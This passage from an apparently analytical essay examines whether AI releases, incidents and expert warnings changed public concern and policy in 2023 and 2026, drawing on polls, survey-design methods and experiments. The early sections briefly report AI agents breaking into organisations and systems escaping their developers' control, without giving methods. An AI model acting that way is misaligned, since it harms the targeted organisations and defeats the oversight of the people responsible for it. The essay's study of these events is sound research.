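To tell the triggers apart by date, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question in early July, in late August and again in the few days between Astra's release and Coxon's resignation. None of the series in the table has polls that close together. The change from August to September in the Reuters/Ipsos series covers the release, the resignation, Amodei's essay and Anthropic's fourth disclosure. It can't measure the initial reaction to the Hugging Face attack, which was already public when the August poll took place. Quinnipiac University's polls are even further apart.

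The more basic problem is that the polls show hardly any rise in concern to attribute to the three triggers. Among the questions repeated in autumn 2026, only the increase among liberals in YouGov's polling comes close to the 14-point jump of 2023, and that increase happened at some point over three years.

Incidents seemed more likely to cause alarm than leaps in ability. They met Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than any product launch had, because they were sudden and harmed identifiable victims. But those victims were organisations, and most people had nothing personally at stake. An attack on a hospital or a bank's customers might have had a different effect. The incidents may also have stopped concern from falling as it had in 2024, or deepened the fears of people who had already given pollsters the most worried answer. If Quinnipiac University repeated its question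 about human survival, the share who were "very concerned" would show any such deepening.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that incidents raised public concern after leaps in ability had failed to. But it doesn't rule out a modest effect, particularly in September, when the Reuters/Ipsos and YouGov results both suggest that concern rose.

### Inquiries, an accord and a dialogue

The clearest official response to an incident came from Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, who opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach can't have prompted it.

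On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and China's president Xi Jinping, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The incident channel suggests that officials had the summer's events in mind. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

Four days after that announcement, Trump met technology executives at the White House. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to voluntary safety principles, and Trump said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. They promised to work with independent auditors who would check whether AI systems behave as their designers intend. Reuters notes that the agreement includes no consequences for a company that fails to comply. The agreement came 17 days after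 Amodei's essay, and its auditors resemble the outside evaluators he had asked for, so the industry's warnings may have influenced it more than the incidents did. But it left out his main idea, a slowdown, which Trump opposed because he thought China would gain from it.

In October Trump created a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". A White House official told Reuters it would ensure "America continues to lead the world" on AI. That goal sounds more like China's 2017 AI plan than a response to systems that had escaped their developers' control.

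Congress had not agreed on any legislation by early October, and members were not expected back in Washington until after the elections. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% thought the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Some of this distrust predated the incidents. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in mid-May, two thirds of Americans surveyed did not expect government policy to make sure that AI was used properly.

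Officials had taken their harshest measure in June, when they banned foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models over what a model might do. After models actually broke into several organisations, officials opened inquiries, arranged talks and accepted promises. The comparison is imperfect, because the feud with Anthropic may have contributed to the June ban, and an inquiry can lead to penalties later. Still, it gives little support to the idea that governments wait for real harm before they act.

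### AI in the November elections

Data centres were the main AI issue in the congressional and state elections of 3 November. In October, 56% of voters, including 43% of Republicans, told Reuters/Ipsos that they wanted limits on building them. Candidates from both parties had called for a pause in construction. In an ABC News poll, about two thirds of adults opposed new data centres in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own communities.

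CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. In The Argument's June poll, 6% of voters had named AI as one of their top two issues. Comparing these figures can't show how much AI's priority rose, because voters can call many things a major factor but could choose only two top issues, and they can dislike data centres without ranking AI among the country's main problems.

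Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. All three states have many data centres, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points out that the winners had hard-line positions against them in their platforms, though data centre regulation was not on most ballots. These victories give other politicians a reason to copy the winners, but they don't prove that the issue decided the elections, since voters had many other reasons to choose a party.

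CBS News concludes that opposition to data centres benefited Democratic candidates, because most opponents voted Democratic. But most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their own area, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the vote. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to handle it better, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

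## How much of the change can be credited to the releases?

The polls of autumn 2026 were taken too far apart to separate the effect of a release from that of an incident or a warning, and every earlier episode has the same problem. To credit a release with a change in opinion, researchers need to know what people would have thought without the release. They can't observe that, so they estimate it by comparing one group of answers with another.

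### Five ways to compare

Comparing surveys taken before and after an event is the weakest method, because it assumes that opinion would have stayed the same without the event. Pew used two such surveys to measure the 14-point rise in American concern in 2023 (Fortune, *Americans don't think ChatGPT and its rivals will have a big impact*, 2023), but too many events happened between them to credit the rise to any one.

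An interrupted time series replaces that assumption with a forecast. Researchers measure opinion many times before an event, project the trend forward and check whether later figures depart from it. Pew had asked its question only twice before 2023. A line through those two readings would have reached about 39% by August 2023, but the actual figure was 52%, so something unusual probably happened that year. But two readings can't show how much opinion normally fluctuates, and the method doesn't identify which event caused the change.

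An event's effect on opinion is easier to isolate when the event happens during a survey. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, by Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, explains how to compare people who answered before the event with people who answered the same survey after it. The paper applies the method to the January 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, which happened during the fieldwork of the European Social Survey. Because the two groups answer within days or weeks of each other, there is less time for anything else to change their opinions.

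Suppose a company releases a model during a survey, so that 500 people answer before the release and 500 after. If about 40% of each group are concerned, each percentage has a standard error (a measure of typical sampling error) of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 500), or about 2.2 points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 points, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6 points. A 14-point jump would be well outside that margin, but a 3-point rise, even if real, could not be distinguished from sampling error. The table shows how the margin changes with the number and timing of the interviews.

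| Interviews | Margin on the change, in points |
|---|---|
| 500 people before, 500 others after | 6.1 |
| 900 people before, 100 others after | 10.1 |
| 2,000 people before, 2,000 others after | 3.0 |
| The same 500 people before and after | 3.6 |

A survey needs to be larger still to detect a small effect reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point rise, it would need about 8,400 respondents, split evenly between the two groups being compared. Real margins of error are also wider than these, because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to match the population.

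The comparison also fails if people with different opinions tend to be interviewed at different times. In 18 of the 21 countries in the 2014 European Social Survey, Muñoz and colleagues found that people who took more attempts to contact tended to be interviewed later. Older people and those without jobs tended to be interviewed early. Older Americans were more concerned about AI than younger ones in 2022 and 2023, so if a survey interviewed older people first, it could hide part of a real rise in concern.

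Some people interviewed after a release will not have heard of it. If only 60% had, as with ChatGPT in late January 2023, and the release raised concern by 10 points among them but had no effect on the rest, concern across the whole sample would rise by only 6 points.

Muñoz and colleagues also distinguish events that coincide with the original event from "collateral events", which the original event sets off, such as a government's response to a terrorist attack. If GPT-4 prompted the Future of Life Institute's March letter, as the letter's central demand suggests, the letter was a collateral event. Comparing opinion before and after the release would then measure the combined effect of the release and the letter. That is useful for judging what difference GPT-4's release made, but not for judging whether demonstrations persuade people better than arguments do.

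None of the main surveys of concern was collecting responses when OpenAI released ChatGPT or GPT-4. The 2023 survey of American local officials was under way when the statement on extinction risk came out on 30 May, so its researchers could compare answers from before and after. But that comparison would test the effect of a warning, not a release. The survey also had only 504 respondents, so even if half had answered before the statement and half after, the margin of error on the difference in support for regulation would be about 8 points.

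Panels reduce the noise, because people who answer twice tend to give similar answers. The last row of the table assumes a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds, the figure for pessimism in the Annenberg panel. Panels also show who changed their minds, but not why, since everyone in a panel lives through the same news. Bargsted (2025), in *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, explores combining panels with the method Muñoz and colleagues describe. If a release came midway through a panel's second round, researchers could use the first round to check whether early and late respondents held similar views beforehand.

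Experiments isolate a cause best because researchers choose at random who receives the treatment. But researchers can't randomly assign some people to a world without ChatGPT, so they can only vary something smaller, such as whether a person uses a chatbot or reads a headline.

### Using a chatbot tends to reassure people

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested how using ChatGPT affected 1,041 working-age British adults in July 2023. Everyone did three short tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complex text. The researchers encouraged 504 people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

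Before collecting the data, Haslberger and colleagues registered their predictions that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid of losing their jobs and more negative about AI. Neither prediction came true. On average, the people encouraged to use ChatGPT were about as likely as the other group to expect to lose their jobs to technology or to someone better at using it. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial, to themselves or in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. They also gave more support to government training for workers, which the researchers interpret as concern for other people's jobs.

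Everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, so newcomers might have reacted more strongly. But 23% said they never used their accounts, and the results were similar when the researchers left out frequent users. More seriously, the control group also knew about ChatGPT, so the experiment measured the effect of using a chatbot, not of learning that such a machine exists, which might alarm people who never try one. Participants also gave their opinions immediately after the tasks, so the effect may not have lasted.

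A smaller experiment, with 220 people in April 2023, had a similar result. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, found that a short conversation with a chatbot made people less afraid of that chatbot and of AI in familiar uses such as medicine, but not of AI in more abstract or speculative areas. Catastrophe is among the most speculative topics in AI, so this result gives less reason than the British one to expect that using AI calms fears of extinction.

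These experiments suggest that use itself did not cause the greater worry about extinction among frequent AI users in YouGov's April 2023 poll.

In a Danish study, *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) asked 5,899 people in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2024 whether the benefits of AI in health care outweighed its risks. By 2024, 20% of them had used ChatGPT. Among those who were unsure in 2022, 29% of the people who then used ChatGPT came to think the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 14% of those who did not use it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes.

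Yet the whole group became more negative. The share who saw mainly benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw mainly risks doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. Isaksen and colleagues describe this change as less pronounced among ChatGPT users. In their unweighted counts, however, the share who saw mainly benefits fell by 5.8 points both among users and among people who had never tried ChatGPT, so something other than use must explain the negative trend.

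Danes also chose for themselves whether to try it. In 2022, 62% of those who later used it saw mainly benefits in medical AI, compared with 35% of the others, and they may have been more willing to change their minds in its favour. The sample was also unusual, as the average age was 65 and almost half the participants had diabetes.

Direct use of chatbots is thus a poor explanation for the alarm of 2023, and may even have reduced it slightly. If a quarter of adults had used a chatbot, and each became 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a threat, the share of all adults who saw it as a threat would have been 2.5 points lower than if no one had used one.

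### Did the news do it?

News coverage is an obvious possible cause of the change. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the Netherlands. The researchers surveyed a panel about ChatGPT four times between January and October 2023 and collected 2,056 articles about it from eleven news organisations. To estimate each person's exposure, they multiplied the number of days a week the person read each outlet by the number of ChatGPT articles it had just published. For example, someone who read only one newspaper, five days a week, would score 100 if it had just run 20 such articles, before the researchers compressed the scale. They also calculated scores that accounted for the articles' tone.

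The share of people who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% at the start of the year to 88% by the autumn. Among people who had not yet heard of it, the researchers' model predicts that 54% of those with fairly high exposure to the coverage would learn about it by the next round, compared with 45% of those with fairly low exposure. But exposure did not predict whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse, or how large they thought its effect would be.

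On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better), the average fell slightly, from 3.58 in January and February to 3.32 in March and April, when GPT-4 and the March letter appeared. It was back at 3.54 by July and August, while American concern was at its new high. The researchers asked for opinions only from people who had heard of ChatGPT, and many had first heard of it that spring, so the average may have fallen because sceptics joined the sample, not because people changed their minds.

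This result is weaker evidence against the influence of news than it looks. Dutch coverage did not become more negative during the year, so it gave readers little cause for alarm. Dubèl and colleagues also measured tone only in sentences that named ChatGPT, so they would have missed a passage on AI and human extinction that did not mention it. Comparing heavy readers with light ones also cannot detect an effect that both groups share. If every outlet, television channel and social media feed carried Hinton's warning in the same week, readers of every newspaper could have become more worried at the same time.

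### Can argument alarm people by itself?

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, in a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience answered a question put to them before and after the event: how likely was AI to cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely without interference?

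Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 gave a higher probability the second time, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates most, by about 12 points on average, and none of them gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

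Because the surveys were only about an hour apart, no outside event is likely to have caused the shift. But there was no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The audience was also far from typical, since they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the comparison, and the speaker was one of the paper's two authors. The talk shows that argument can change the views of sympathetic newcomers, at least briefly.

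Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested weaker messages on many more people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about the threat to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

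Critics of the 2023 letters feared that talk of extinction would draw concern away from harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe. But the researchers measured opinions just after people read the headlines, and a person can accept that AI is capable of catastrophe without worrying about it.

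Some campaigners doubt that such messages achieve much. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Their advice fits the voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction likely but gave AI low priority. But the advice is about mobilising people, and a message that fails to do that can still change what they believe.

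### What would a document have to show?

These methods suit the study of opinion, where researchers can compare hundreds of people. A government decision happens only once, so historians and political scientists use process tracing to explain it. They list rival explanations, work out what evidence each would have left, and look for that evidence in documents and testimony.

Some evidence can rule out an explanation. If officials settled on a policy in February, a model released in March did not cause it. Political scientists call this a hoop test, and passing it does little to support an explanation. A "smoking gun" is evidence that strongly supports an explanation, such as a minute in which a minister orders a policy because of a model she has just seen. Its absence would prove little, since ministers do not write everything down.

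A release can matter to a decision in different ways, and each leaves different evidence.

| Claim about the release | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary: officials would not have made the decision then without it | Officials had rejected or ignored the idea, then took it up and cited the release | A plan or budget for the measure from before the release |
| Sufficient: it was enough, given how the government normally worked | Officials chose the measure before experts or companies pressed for it | Weeks of unchanged policy afterwards, or a similar release that led to nothing |
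| Merely the occasion: it set the date of a decision already on its way | A finished proposal that was waiting for an announcement | Large changes to the proposal's purpose after the release |

Rishi Sunak's decision to hold a summit on AI safety, announced on 7 June 2023, is a useful case because his government left a clear series of public statements. GPT-4's release was not enough on its own to prompt the summit, since almost six weeks later ministers still presented their AI taskforce mainly as a route to growth. But the models seem to have influenced more than the summit's date, because no plan for a summit from before ChatGPT has come to light and the government's language about AI changed substantially in May.

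The claim that the releases were necessary passes its hoop test, since the decision to hold a summit came after them. There is also some positive evidence for it. British specialists had given similar warnings for years without a summit resulting, and some of the experts who issued warnings in 2023, like Bengio, had changed their minds because of recent models. ChatGPT and GPT-4 together were therefore probably necessary for a summit on this subject in 2023, but the evidence isn't enough to separate their effects.

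Direct evidence that the releases persuaded officials to act is missing. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how society assesses existential risk from AI, notes that the question had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before the summit. This shows that officials discussed the subject, but not who or what persuaded them to. The briefing papers for Sunak's meeting with the company heads on 24 May would be more informative. If they described tests of GPT-4, the model would have had a direct role, or an indirect one if they relied on Hinton's resignation and the open letters. If they showed that officials wanted a summit before choosing its topic, the releases would have influenced only the topic.

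### Did shocks do more than argument?

The simplest reason to credit the releases is their timing. Eight years of argument after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had little visible effect on American concern about AI or on policy towards extreme risks, and both changed within a year of ChatGPT's release.

The same reasoning also counts against crediting the shocks, because no survey shows concern jumping before well-known scientists began issuing warnings in spring 2023. If the rise required both a release and a warning, the credit can't be divided between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that concern would have been 38% with neither, 38% with the warnings alone, 40% with the releases alone and 52% with both. Removing the releases would lower concern by 14 points and removing the warnings would lower it by 12, which adds up to 26 points even though the total rise was only 14.

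Researchers could test for such a combined effect by showing one group a striking demonstration, another a warning, a third both and a fourth neither. None of the experiments described here did this. Hoes and Gilardi tested warnings without a demonstration, while Haslberger and colleagues tested AI use without a warning.

The history of policy gives a better idea of what arguments about AI contributed, which was an account of what kind of problem the technology posed. Officials in Italy and China applied their existing concerns about personal data and political content to chatbots, whereas Britain, where specialists had argued about catastrophe for years, organised its response around that danger.

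Debate about AI also produced organisers, such as those behind the open letters, and proposals, such as requiring very large training runs to be reported. Officials would have found it much harder to write a technical rule about computing power within months if specialists had not already worked on one. This is close to what Kingdon's account predicts.

Bostrom's argument depends on two claims: that machines could become extremely capable, and that such machines would be hard to control. The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 made the first more believable but gave little evidence for the second. Consistent with this, AI researchers in 2023 expected advanced AI much sooner than before, but their median estimate of the chance of disaster had not changed. A release was enough to make the danger seem near to people who already accepted that capable machines would be dangerous, but those who had never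 considered the problem of control needed someone to make the argument.

But later events do not fit well with the idea that shock and argument work best together. In September 2026 a major release, break-ins by AI agents and warnings from the heads of leading laboratories came close together, yet the results of repeated polls hardly changed. Each condition added to explain this, such as that AI was no longer new or that many people were already worried, makes the idea harder to disprove. Some changes also happened without a famous release. Before ChatGPT, British support for government planning against AI had grown considerably and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act.
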